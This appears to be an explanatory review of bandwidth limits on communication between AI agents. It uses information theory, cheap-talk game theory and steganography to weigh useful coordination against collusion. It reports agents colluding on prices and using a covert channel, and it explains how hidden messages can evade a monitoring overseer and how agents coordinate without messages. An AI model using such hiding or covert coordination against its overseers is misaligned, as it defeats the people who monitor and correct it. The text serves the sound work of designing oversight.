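# Limiting communication bandwidth between AI agents: effects on useful coordination and on collusion

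## What a bandwidth limit between AI agents is and what it is meant to achieve

A bandwidth limit between AI agents is a cap on how much they may send one another. AI agents are programs, mostly built on large language models, that carry out long tasks with little human help, and developers increasingly run them in teams. The cap can apply to the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes), messages, rounds of exchange, permitted symbols or recipients. The overseer is the person or system that reads, filters or restricts what the agents send. Agents that share a task have to exchange information, but they can also use that exchange to coordinate against the people they work for. A bandwidth limit is meant to prevent such collusion while preserving the useful exchange.

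*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed virtual machine with no internet access, and a gateway connected the sandboxes to a shared code repository and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. A shared record of this kind seems to be necessary. In early attempts at the same proof, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform that recorded which pieces were ready to work on solved the problem.

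Suppose an overseer at that gateway has to decide how much communication to let through. If each agent may post only the number of the statement it is working on, the team avoids most duplicated effort, but a helper that has found a dead end cannot warn the others. Free-form notes would allow that warning, but they would just as easily allow helpers to agree to be lenient about one another's mistakes. To compare the two rules, the overseer needs a unit for measuring how much information each lets through.

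### Counting a message in bits

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon's 1948 paper that founded information theory, measures information by the number of messages the sender could have chosen, whatever those messages mean. Choosing one of N equally likely messages conveys log₂ N bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit if both answers are equally likely. The proof team had 60 statements to prove, so naming one of them conveys at most about 5.9 bits.

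Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome. It equals the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability p. Entropy measures unpredictability, so it falls when some outcomes are more likely than others. For example, if an agent reports "working" 99 times in 100 and "stuck" once, its reports have an entropy of about 0.08 bits each, because the reader could nearly always have guessed them.

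Shannon used "channel" to mean the medium that carries a signal, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light. For AI agents, the word has to cover any means by which one agent's behaviour can affect what another agent observes. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini gave 16 agents no way to message one another. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, called a lock file, into a shared folder, and the others saw the file and chose a different task. A cap on messages would have had no effect on this team, because the agents communicated through other channels, including the lock files and the code.

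A channel's capacity is the most bits it can reliably carry, per use or per second. In Shannon's example, a teletype has 32 symbols that each represent five bits, so a machine that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits a second. Shannon notes that this is a maximum and that the actual rate depends on the source feeding the channel. The agent with two status words has a channel with a capacity of one bit per report and uses about a twelfth of that, but it could start choosing between the words evenly at any time. An overseer who limits capacity therefore limits the most that agents could reliably send, even if they usually send less.

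A language model's vocabulary size limits how much information each token can carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits, and a 32-token message carries at most about 530 bits. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how agents can communicate without text, gives a limit of 15 to 17 bits per token for typical vocabularies.

Ordinary text falls far short of this. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a language model over 925 stories from Reddit and recorded how improbable it found each successive token. The average was 2.56 nats (units based on natural logarithms), or about 3.7 bits. At that rate, 32 tokens carry roughly 118 bits. The per-token rate is consistent with the older estimate of about one bit per letter of English, compared with 4.8 bits if all 27 characters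 were equally likely. It also fits experiments in which people guess the next character, such as those in *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), which reports about 1.2 bits per character for Ukrainian and nearly the same for English. Messages between agents might have a lower rate than stories because status reports are repetitive, although file names and numbers would raise it. The number of these bits that could carry a hidden message depends on how closely the text must follow normal usage.

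Agents can communicate without text. Liu reviews methods by which one model passes its internal state, a long list of numbers that people can't read without special tools, directly into another model's computation. A single state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits, about the most that 2,400 tokens could carry, though a receiver couldn't use all of it. A rule that agents may communicate only in text is therefore already a severe bandwidth limit, even if it doesn't cap the number of tokens.

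### What an overseer can cap

Limits on communication between AI agents can take several forms, which reduce different quantities. The most obvious is a message budget, which caps the number of tokens in one message. This alone doesn't limit the total amount of information an agent can send, because the agent can send another message. The maximum total for one sender is the number of tokens per message multiplied by the bits per token and the number of messages sent.

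Some researchers therefore set a communication budget for the whole task. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) allows 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens per case and counts every copy delivered to a recipient. Under the smallest budget, an agent could send a 64-token message to one other agent or a 21-token message to three. A limit on message length alone would not restrict broadcasting in this way. The system withholds an oversized message entirely instead of shortening it.

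A cap on rounds also lowers the total, but it reduces the agents' chances to reply, which a count of bits does not capture. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment with separate settings for token budgets, the number of messages and the order of speakers. In one of its tasks, a team has to compute a payroll tax, and only one participant knows that a worker called George received $5,012. Any whole-dollar amount below $10,000 fits into 13.3 bits, which is less than the most a single token can carry. The harder part is that the participant who knows the amount has to realise that the others need it, and they cannot ask for it if everyone speaks at once in a single round.

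An overseer can also restrict which symbols agents may use. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) notes that information per token is at most log₂ of the size of the effective alphabet, so agents confined to 1,024 permitted words send at most 10 bits per word instead of 16.6. Cutting the vocabulary a hundredfold therefore lowers the ceiling by only about 40%. A fixed message format is much more restrictive. If the members of the proof team could post only a statement number and one of four statuses, there would be 240 possible messages, each carrying at most 7.9 bits. An agent would have to send about 67 of them to match the maximum information in one unrestricted 32-token note.

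Milder rules about the form of messages have milder effects, which can be calculated. In Shannon's model of the telegraph, one rule forbids two spaces in a row, and the capacity is 0.539 bits per unit of time. Without the rule, the same method gives about 0.60, so a restriction few operators would notice reduces capacity by about a tenth.

The remaining choice is which agents may talk to each other. In Anthropic's coding product, this is a setting. A subagent normally returns its result to the agent that called it, whereas members of an agent team message each other directly. If 1,000 agents are connected only through one of them, the hub, there are 999 links, compared with 499,500 if every agent is connected to every other. With a hub, the other agents can reach each other only through it, which is useful if the overseer watches the hub and the hub is honest. Each remaining link can still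 carry as much as before.

### Coordinating with and without messages

These caps act most directly on open messages, which an overseer can read and count. Agents might also use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text (the cover text). A length cap still limits this, since a shorter cover text leaves less room for the hidden message. A cap works much less well on a covert channel, a path for information that was never meant to carry messages. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki in September 2026, describes agents that used a small German volunteer wiki as a covert channel, which a cap on a team's official messages would not limit.

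Agents can also coordinate without messages. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they watch and match one another's moves. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, doubt that this distinction will hold for AI agents, whose communication can take forms very different from ours. They point out that two decisions become correlated only if some information links the systems that make them, but the link may be a common cause instead of a message. Copies of the same model share such a cause. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents on the same model started a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) with the identical name "mvp-game-loop". The duplication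 was only a nuisance, but no cap on messages would have reduced it.

### Cooperation and collusion

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It takes the same abilities as useful coordination and differs only in being unwanted. In a simulated market that Anthropic ran, one seller wrote to its competitors that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". If a helper in the proof team made the same offer about lemmas, it would be useful, but among sellers it means customers pay more.

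Collusion.wiki uses a different test, whether agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers did not intend. Developers' intentions are a poor guide for setting a cap, though, because a team may well find a useful way of sharing work that nobody planned. It is better to define collusion as coordination that harms the people the agents serve or third parties. The overseer still has to recognise the harm, and a filter for signs of coordination will flag every functioning team. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls this the boundary problem, and warns that harsh penalties for coordination could make agents give up legitimate cooperation too. A bandwidth limit is attractive because an overseer can enforce it by counting tokens, without judging what each message is for.

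### From proposal to testable claim

In their discussion of steganography, Hammond and colleagues raise the idea of preventing collusion by monitoring agents' communication and constraining it, for instance to natural language. They add that models might learn to conceal messages within such text. They hope partly to protect oversight, because many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe have one system check or challenge another, and these may fail if the two cooperate. They also cite 2022 economic work by Cartea and others in which coarser price steps obstructed collusion between sellers by limiting the prices they could use, much as a bandwidth limit restricts the messages agents can send.

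In its *Collusion* funding call, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for mitigation strategies that include "restricted communication protocols and/or control of communication channels". It also asks for general results on which conditions, including forms of communication, make collusion easier or harder. It is unlikely to fund work that finds a correlation in only one particular setting. That standard seems right, because an overseer can learn little about whether a bandwidth cap will work in one game from whether it worked in another.

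Regulators have placed similar limits on companies. Idowu and colleagues describe a European Commission case in which container shipping companies had been signalling future price rises through public announcements. The Commission imposed no fines but made the companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest disabling communication channels as a sanction after collusion is detected.

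In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) built a restricted protocol for language-model agents. A message enters the shared record only if a small verifying program accepts a proof that the message follows fixed rules for its form and accompanying data fields. Tailor derives an upper bound on how much information can still leak, explicitly counting the residual channels. There is also a lower bound, because an agent that can choose between several valid messages can convey information through its choice. The strictest version takes a median of 27.5 seconds per turn, which would be tolerable for a nightly audit but far too slow for a team exchanging thousands of messages.

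All these proposals rest on the empirical claim that an overseer can limit capacity enough to remove most of the harm agents do by colluding while keeping most of their useful work. Let C be the capacity allowed, W(C) the useful work done at that capacity, and H(C) the harm from collusion. An overseer might require W(C) to be at least 95%, and H(C) at most 10%, of what the same agents produce with no limit. Whether the claim is true can depend on the task and on which cap produces a given C.

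Some evidence suggests that W levels off early as bandwidth increases. In *Be My Eye* (2026), robots retrieve markers and share what they see as a small number of learned tokens. They scored 90.5% on the task with 4 tokens, 97.6% with 16 and 100% with 32, which matched a method that sent five times as many. Each token is a list of numbers rather than a word, so bit counts for text do not carry over. The experiment also involved no collusion. Hammond and colleagues list limits on the space and time available for messages among the ordinary causes of failed cooperation, so a bandwidth limit can lower W.

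H is harder to measure. *Colosseum* (2026) does it by giving the whole team an explicit objective, letting some members pursue a joint objective of their own, and recording how far the outcome departs from the team's objective, which can then be plotted against C. H can stay above zero even when C is zero. Anthropic's sellers still colluded after the experimenters removed every direct channel, by matching the prices on a public board. A short message can also cause great harm. Two sellers choosing among 100 possible prices can agree on one with about 6.6 bits. If the honest part of their job takes more than that, a cap on total bits that is tight enough to prevent the agreement will also stop the work.

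## What cheap-talk theory says about how much agents need to say

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, not binding and not required to be true. Most of what AI agents write to one another fits that description. The theory can be used to calculate how many distinct messages can carry information between parties whose interests differ, and how many bits a group needs to settle on a joint plan. These numbers are mostly small, which makes it harder for an overseer to prevent collusion by capping tokens.

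### How conflict of interest limits informative talk

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver needs in order to act. In the simplest version, this is a number θ, called the state, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − θ)², so it wants the action to equal the state. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants the action to exceed the state by b. Both sides know b, the sender's bias, which measures their conflict of interest. For example, a helper agent might tell its leader how much computing time a task needs, while preferring to receive slightly more.

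Suppose b is 0.05 and the receiver believes every number it hears. A sender that observes 0.40 would then report 0.45 and get exactly the action it prefers. A receiver that knows this will discount the report, which gives the sender a reason to exaggerate further, so precise reports can't remain believable. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. The receiver responds with the midpoint of that interval. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist.

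A sender whose state lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints. Otherwise, senders just to one side of the boundary would do better by naming the other interval. The action the boundary sender prefers, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) shows that this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the lowest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). That length must be positive, so the maximum number of distinct messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

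With b = 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so the sender can use at most three distinct messages, or about 1.58 bits. The intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cut points at 0.133 and 0.467. At the lower cut point, the sender's preferred action is 0.183, halfway between the midpoints 0.067 and 0.300, as the condition requires. The three messages aren't equally likely, so their entropy is lower, about 1.40 bits.

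Jain and Roy give the receiver's expected loss with N messages as 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. The table compares the example with the case where interests coincide.

| Distinct messages | Bits | Receiver's loss, b = 0 | Receiver's loss, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.005 | no such equilibrium |
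| 8 | 3 | 0.001 | no such equilibrium |

When the conflict of interest b is 0.05, a single bit lowers the loss by 0.060, about 89% of the attainable 0.067. Another 0.58 bits achieves the rest, and adding more capacity has no further benefit. Conflict of interest therefore limits how much information the sender can convey long before bandwidth does. For a sender to make full use of even one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, b would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

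When b is zero, by contrast, each additional bit divides the loss by four, so any cap on bits increases the loss. This is a problem for an overseer because agents that collude successfully share an interest, just as honest teammates do, and a cap constrains both groups. Giving potential colluders conflicting interests may be more selective. In this model, raising b from 0.05 to 0.10 reduces the number of usable messages from three to two, and from 0.25 upwards no message conveys any information.

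In the worked example, more elaborate ways of talking would barely reduce the receiver's loss. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) cites a proof by Goltsman and others that this loss can't fall below b(1 − b)/3, even if an impartial mediator relays the messages. For b = 0.05 the limit is 0.0158, compared with 0.0159 for three plain messages. The same limit applies to extra rounds of conversation, because a mediator could reproduce their effect.

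Blume and colleagues also found that a slightly unreliable channel can be better than a perfect one. With b = 0.1, the best equilibrium on a perfect channel has two messages and a loss of 0.0308. If the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one, three messages become possible and the loss falls to 0.0300. A receiver who hears a message signalling a low state allows for an error and chooses a somewhat higher action. That is closer to what the sender wants, so the sender has less reason to exaggerate. For b between 0.25 and 0.5, noise makes some communication possible where a perfect channel permits none. The gain in the example is tiny, but an overseer who randomly corrupts messages to disrupt collusion could end up helping the agents communicate.

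These figures come from one stylised game. In a different game with quadratic payoffs, *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) finds an even tighter limit of effectively one bit, because a player's public message can lead the others to at most two different average estimates of what it knows. Babichenko and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023), prove more generally that if there are n possible states, a sender needs at most n signals to obtain any payoff it could get in equilibrium.

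The first bit doesn't always provide most of the benefit, though. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) studies senders that can commit in advance to a rule for what they will report, which cheap talk excludes. Giving these senders slightly more than two messages can raise their payoff substantially. Protocols such as Tailor's, which reject any message that violates fixed rules, might give AI agents some of this power to commit. If so, the figures for cheap talk would understate the value of extra capacity.

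### Choosing one plan among several

The game with b = 0.05 has equilibria with one, two and three messages. In the one-message equilibrium, known as babbling, the sender's words are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is always an equilibrium of cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel show that both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages, and economists usually assume they play that one. In other games it is less clear which equilibrium to play, and the main use of talk may be to choose one.

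The stag hunt is the usual example. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) gives language models a version in which two players each choose A or B. Each gets 5 if both choose A, and 1 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets nothing and the other gets 3. Each player does best by matching the other, so both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria. (There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random.) One bit is enough to select between the first two, and selecting one of K equally plausible equilibria takes log₂ K bits.

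Agents need to agree on an equilibrium only once. If two sellers use 6.6 bits to settle on one of 100 prices and keep to it for 1,000 rounds, they average less than 0.01 bits per round, so a limit on the length of each message will hardly affect them. The formula also assumes that the agents start with no idea which equilibrium the other will choose. Copies of one model may need no bits at all because they may share a strong default, as the 18 agents that independently chose the same branch name did.

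An agent can name an equilibrium without being believed. In the stag hunt above, a player who intends to choose B still gets 3 instead of 1 if the partner chooses A. It therefore wants the partner to choose A whatever it plans to do itself, so its promise to choose A reveals nothing about its plans. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. Messages in that model are uninformative in every stationary equilibrium, and adding any finite number of free rounds doesn't change this. This is a reason to doubt that more bandwidth always increases coordination. The conclusion seems too strong for language models, however, since the agents that Lorè and colleagues tested reached mutual cooperation more often when they could exchange a sentence before acting.

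Agents can also use talk to find out whether a joint plan is worth attempting. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) describe N villagers who each have a private cost of hunting, drawn uniformly from between 0 and slightly more than 1. Everyone gains 1 if all of them hunt, and nobody gains otherwise. Without communication, the only equilibrium is that nobody hunts. If each villager first announces "yes" or "no", there is an equilibrium in which those with costs of at most 1 say "yes", and everyone hunts if all have said "yes". With ten villagers and costs of up to 1.05, these ten bits raise the chance of a hunt from zero to 61%, and more bits would add nothing in this equilibrium. The same calculation applies if the joint plan is a cartel.

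In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, a more general way for players to coordinate. A mediator draws a joint plan at random and privately tells each player its own part. The plan is an equilibrium if every player does best to follow its recommendation, given what that recommendation implies about the others. In Lorè and colleagues' snowdrift game, for example, two players get 3 each if both choose A and nothing if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 1. Players who choose independently, each picking A a third of the time, are in equilibrium but average only 1.67 each, because they often both choose B. If a coin toss decides who plays B, each averages 3 and neither gains by disobeying.

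The recommendation takes one bit per player, and neither player has to send it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) credits Aumann with the idea that a small signal can select among many joint equilibria, and builds a security argument on that idea.

### The bits needed to act together repeatedly

Choosing a plan once takes little communication, but agents often have to respond to new information in every round. Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, calculate how much communication this takes. One agent's action X is random, and a second agent has to choose an action Y that is related to X in some desired way. The rate required is the mutual information between X and Y, which is the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other.

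Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y should match it. Perfect matching takes one bit per round. Matching 89% of the time takes 1 − h(0.89) bits, or about 0.5, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Matching 75% of the time takes about 0.19 bits, and guessing with no communication matches 50% of the time. A bandwidth cap that stops agents from coordinating perfectly may still let them coordinate fairly well.

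Dividing up work takes even less communication. Cuff and colleagues find that if one agent receives one of k tasks at random and another has to pick a different one, the required rate is log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits. For the 60 statements of the Fermat proof team, that is about 0.024 bits, whereas naming the statement takes 5.9. So an honest team could in principle avoid duplicating work even under a very tight bandwidth cap.

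These rates are averages over long sequences, and a sender can reach them only if it knows many of its actions in advance and encodes them together. An agent that has to respond to one event at a time can't do this. It would need a whole bit to let its partner avoid its task. For instance, it could say whether it has task 1, and the partner would then take task 2 if it does and task 1 if it doesn't.

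Cuff and colleagues also note that agents with access to the same random source, such as a shared clock reading, can produce any joint pattern of behaviour without communicating, provided chance hasn't fixed any agent's action. The agents must have agreed beforehand, or learned in training, how to use the source. Sellers could take turns winning contracts in this way. Communication becomes necessary only when one agent's behaviour has to depend on something only another agent knows.

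Agents can pass even private information through their actions, without sending a message. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (2011) discusses a cooperative penny-matching game where this happens. Two partners choose heads or tails in each round, and they score if both match a fair coin. One partner knows every toss in advance, while the other sees only past tosses and moves. If the informed partner always matches the coin, the other can only guess, and they score half the time. They do better if the informed partner sometimes chooses the wrong side on purpose, which loses that round but can give the other information about later tosses.

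Entropy limits how well this can work. The tosses contain one bit per round, and the uninformed partner learns about them only from the record of play, so it must learn an average of at least one bit per round that it couldn't predict. If the partners score with probability v, a round can supply at most h(v) + (1 − v)log₂ 3 bits, since a failure can take three forms. This falls below one bit once v exceeds about 0.81, so the partners might still score up to about 81% of the time without any messages.

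*Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2003) characterises how much information an informed player can convey at best through play in this way. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (2006), by the same three economists, determines which payoffs are possible in equilibrium when communication reduces the players' payoffs or is limited. The penny-matching game suits this kind of signalling because the partners' interests coincide and they lose little by missing a round. An agent that had to do visibly poor work to signal would lose more, and an overseer might notice.

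### Why cartels talk

Companies that fix prices usually have more trouble checking that everyone keeps to the agreed price than choosing it. In *On Communication and Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2016) study a model by George Stigler in which firms can secretly cut their prices and can't see their rivals' prices or sales. A firm whose sales fall can't tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has weakened. Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which firms can sustain near-perfect collusion with cheap talk, while every equilibrium without talk falls short of it by some fixed margin.

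Sales reports can deter secret price cuts even though a firm that cheats on price can also lie about its sales. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two firms report each month whether their sales were high or low. While both keep to the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so honest reports match 90% of the time. A firm that secretly cuts its price attracts customers in good and bad months alike, so it can no longer infer its rival's sales from its own. If the cut makes the rival's sales low in 60% of months instead of 50%, the cheater does best to report low sales every month, which matches the rival's report only 60% of the time. Cheating therefore raises the chance of a mismatch from 10% to at least 40%, and both firms keep to the agreed price for fear that mismatches will start a price war. Without the reports, the victim would see only its own sales, and a rise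 in low months from 50% to 60% is weak grounds for starting a price war.

In this example, each firm sends one bit a month. Reducing the message limit from 1,000 tokens to one would leave the cartel intact, but blocking messages altogether would remove its means of monitoring. If AI sellers were in the same position, an overseer should care much more about whether they can talk at all than about how much they say.

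A complete ban would have to cover substitutes for the reports. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, examine the rule that competitors may legally exchange aggregate sales data, perhaps through a third party. The rationale is that a total doesn't identify the firm that cut its price. With only two firms, however, each can subtract its own sales from the total and learn the other's. Spector (2019), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, shows that unverifiable reports can help a cartel even when the true figures become public later. Firms can use the reports to reallocate market share after an unexpected swing, which reduces their need for price wars.

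All of this depends on prices being secret. Sellers who can see one another's prices can detect a price cut directly, so taking away their messages does much less to hinder collusion. Anthropic's simulated sellers, for example, matched prices on a public board.

### Whether language models play equilibria

The limits from information theory hold however an agent reasons. For example, no agent can match a partner's fair coin flips 89% of the time with less than half a bit of information per flip. The equilibrium results are more fragile because they assume that each player anticipates the others' strategies and chooses its own best response.

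*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eight language models the role of sender in the Crawford–Sobel game and collecting 39,569 messages at biases between 0 and 0.12. Outside the conditions that described the equilibrium, the models typically stated the true number plus their bias, and did not report intervals. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. At a bias of 0.12, where theory permits two messages, the models' messages conveyed about 3.5 of the 4.3 bits needed to place the true number in one of 20 equal bins, compared with about 0.8 bits in the equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made little difference.

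When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The two successful models may have recalled the formula, because it is standard and the prompt supplied the number of intervals. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes corrected the prompt when that number was impossible.

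The experiment does not show that the models are honest by nature, because vagueness could not benefit the sender. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned what the sender's messages meant. A fully revealing sender lost b², while one that followed the equilibrium lost more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness would benefit the sender. In simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, which they cite, reinforcement-learning agents trained inside such a game became less informative as the bias grew. People, like the models, often tell a receiver more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

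Other evidence suggests that some models are far from equilibrium in much simpler settings. Lorè and colleagues had four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, play repeated games without talking. In one game, one action was better whatever the partner did, yet in 591 of 600 pairings of Qwen 2.5 7B with itself, both players switched actions every round. Larger models may well do better, but O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, point to a tension between a model's training as a helpful assistant and its role as a competitor, which greater size may not remove.

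These departures from theory matter in two ways for an overseer choosing a cap. With b = 0.05, theory implies that a limit of three messages does no harm. But if a helper openly adds 0.05 to the truth, its leader can recover the state exactly, and a three-message cap would block some of the information the agents were willing to share, leaving a loss of at least 0.009. The same openness also weakens the protection against collusion that conflict of interest provides. Rival sellers that ought to distrust each other's messages might tell the truth and be believed, and so collude where rational players could not.

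## How much can be hidden in a message of a given length

Two sellers need only a few bits to agree on a price, and perhaps one bit a month to check up on each other. Colluding agents could hide so few bits in messages about their ordinary work, and an overseer who read every message might not notice. The overseer can at least limit the length of the messages, and information theory gives an upper bound on how much a message of a given length can hide.

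### The prisoners' problem

Simmons described the prisoners' problem in 1983, and Hopper, Langford and von Ahn retell it in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape but can write to each other only through a warden. If the warden finds anything that looks like a code, both go into solitary confinement. Encryption doesn't help them, because it hides the content of a secret but not its existence. Alice has to write an ordinary-looking letter from which Bob can recover the plan, using a key they already share. Among AI agents, the overseer is the warden and the letter might be a status report.

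How ordinary a message looks can be measured statistically, and Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, traces the usual measure to Cachin. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and Q the distribution of messages that contain a payload. The relative entropy between them is the average of log₂(P/Q) over ordinary messages. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Cachin calls a hiding method ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε. For example, suppose an agent ordinarily uses two phrasings equally often, and hiding a payload shifts the split to 55–45. The relative entropy is then about 0.007 bits per use.

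A small ε limits every possible detector. If an overseer wrongly flags a fraction α of ordinary messages and misses a fraction β of altered ones, then

α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε.

If the overseer raises no false alarms, α is zero and the condition reduces to β ≥ 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.01, β is at least 0.993, so the overseer catches less than 0.7% of altered messages. At the same ε, an overseer who flags 5% of ordinary messages can catch at most 8% of altered ones, compared with 5% if it flagged messages at random. These limits hold however much computing power the overseer has.

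### The entropy ceiling

If ε is zero, altered messages have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, and no detector does better than chance. This perfect concealment limits the size of Alice's payload. A payload of k bits has 2^k equally likely values, and Bob must be able to tell from the text which value she sent. The text must therefore be at least as unpredictable as the payload, with an entropy of at least k bits. Because the altered text has the same distribution as ordinary text, it also has the same entropy. So a payload that Alice conceals perfectly and Bob decodes reliably can't exceed the entropy of the cover text.

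For the agent that reports "working" 99 times in 100 and "stuck" once, this limit is about 0.08 bits per report. The agent can therefore hide at most about 8 bits in 100 reports, although the same two words could openly carry 100 bits.

In a 2009 journal version, Hopper and colleagues prove a stricter limit for cases where the overseer can choose which payloads to test the sender on. Suppose the most common message makes up one in eight of Alice's ordinary messages, and she wants to be able to send any of 16 payloads. For a given key, Bob must always read that message as the same payload, so averaged over the 16 payloads, it can appear at most one time in 16. For at least one payload, it must therefore appear no more than half as often as it should, and an overseer who counts messages while Alice sends that payload will eventually notice. In general, the payload can't exceed the min-entropy,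 which is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability of the most common message. By this standard, the agent with two status words would have to send 69 reports to hide one reliable yes-or-no answer, even though the ordinary entropy of those reports is about 5.6 bits.

Unlike these limits, the main theorem Hopper and colleagues proved in 2002 favours the sender. They assumed that the overseer has realistic rather than unlimited computing power, and that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, and ordinary encryption depends on them. Under these assumptions, two parties who share a key can hide information in messages so well that no efficient program can distinguish them from ordinary ones with more than a negligible advantage. This holds even if the program knows the hiding method and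 has unlimited examples of ordinary messages, as long as it lacks the key. The 2009 version adds a converse, that secure hiding requires both one-way functions and the ability to draw samples of ordinary text.

This matters for how an overseer divides effort between reading messages and limiting them. According to Hopper and colleagues, US Defense Department guidance on covert channels recommends limiting their bandwidth where removing them would cost too much, and requires audits to detect their use. If the theorem applies, the audits can fail completely against a competent sender, but the bandwidth limit still holds.

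The theorem requires Alice to sample ordinary text perfectly, drawing as many independent examples as she needs from any point in the conversation. Real senders may not be able to do this. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of their methods, since a person asked for many independent versions of the same letter would fall into patterns that a warden could exploit.

A sender that knows ordinary text only through samples also faces a computational limit. A method that works for every kind of text can hide at most log₂ t bits in a message if the sender draws t samples, so ten bits take about 1,000 samples and 20 bits about a million. This limit doesn't apply to software that uses the probabilities a language model computes for every possible next token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that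 existing methods for language models can hide almost as many bits as the entropy of the response. Purpose-built software can therefore come close to the maximum set by entropy, although in experiments, models that have to hide messages through their own choice of words hide much less.

### When the sender's model of ordinary text is wrong

A sender with a slightly wrong idea of ordinary text leaves a small trace with each alteration, and as the text gets longer, these traces add up faster than random variation does. For the agent whose two phrasings shift from 50–50 to 55–45, an overseer expects 50 of each phrasing in 100 uses, with a standard deviation of 5, so a count of 55 is unremarkable. In 10,000 uses, the overseer expects 5,000 of each with a standard deviation of 50, so a count of 5,500 is overwhelming evidence of alteration. To stay within one standard deviation, the sender can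 now shift the count by only 50, which is ten times the shift possible in 100 uses, in a hundred times as much text.

Ker states the general result, the square-root law, for a payload of m bits hidden in a text of n elements. As the text gets longer, some detector approaches perfect accuracy if m grows faster than √n, while every detector approaches random guessing if m grows more slowly. The simplest proof assumes that the elements are independent, which is not true of words. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, extends the law to sequences in which each element depends on the one before. Ker also reports that the accuracy of practical detectors for hidden data in images followed the law.

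As *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains, under the square root law four times as much cover allows twice the payload at the same risk of detection, but the law does not supply the constant needed to calculate the payload in bits. That constant depends on how badly the sender misjudges ordinary text.

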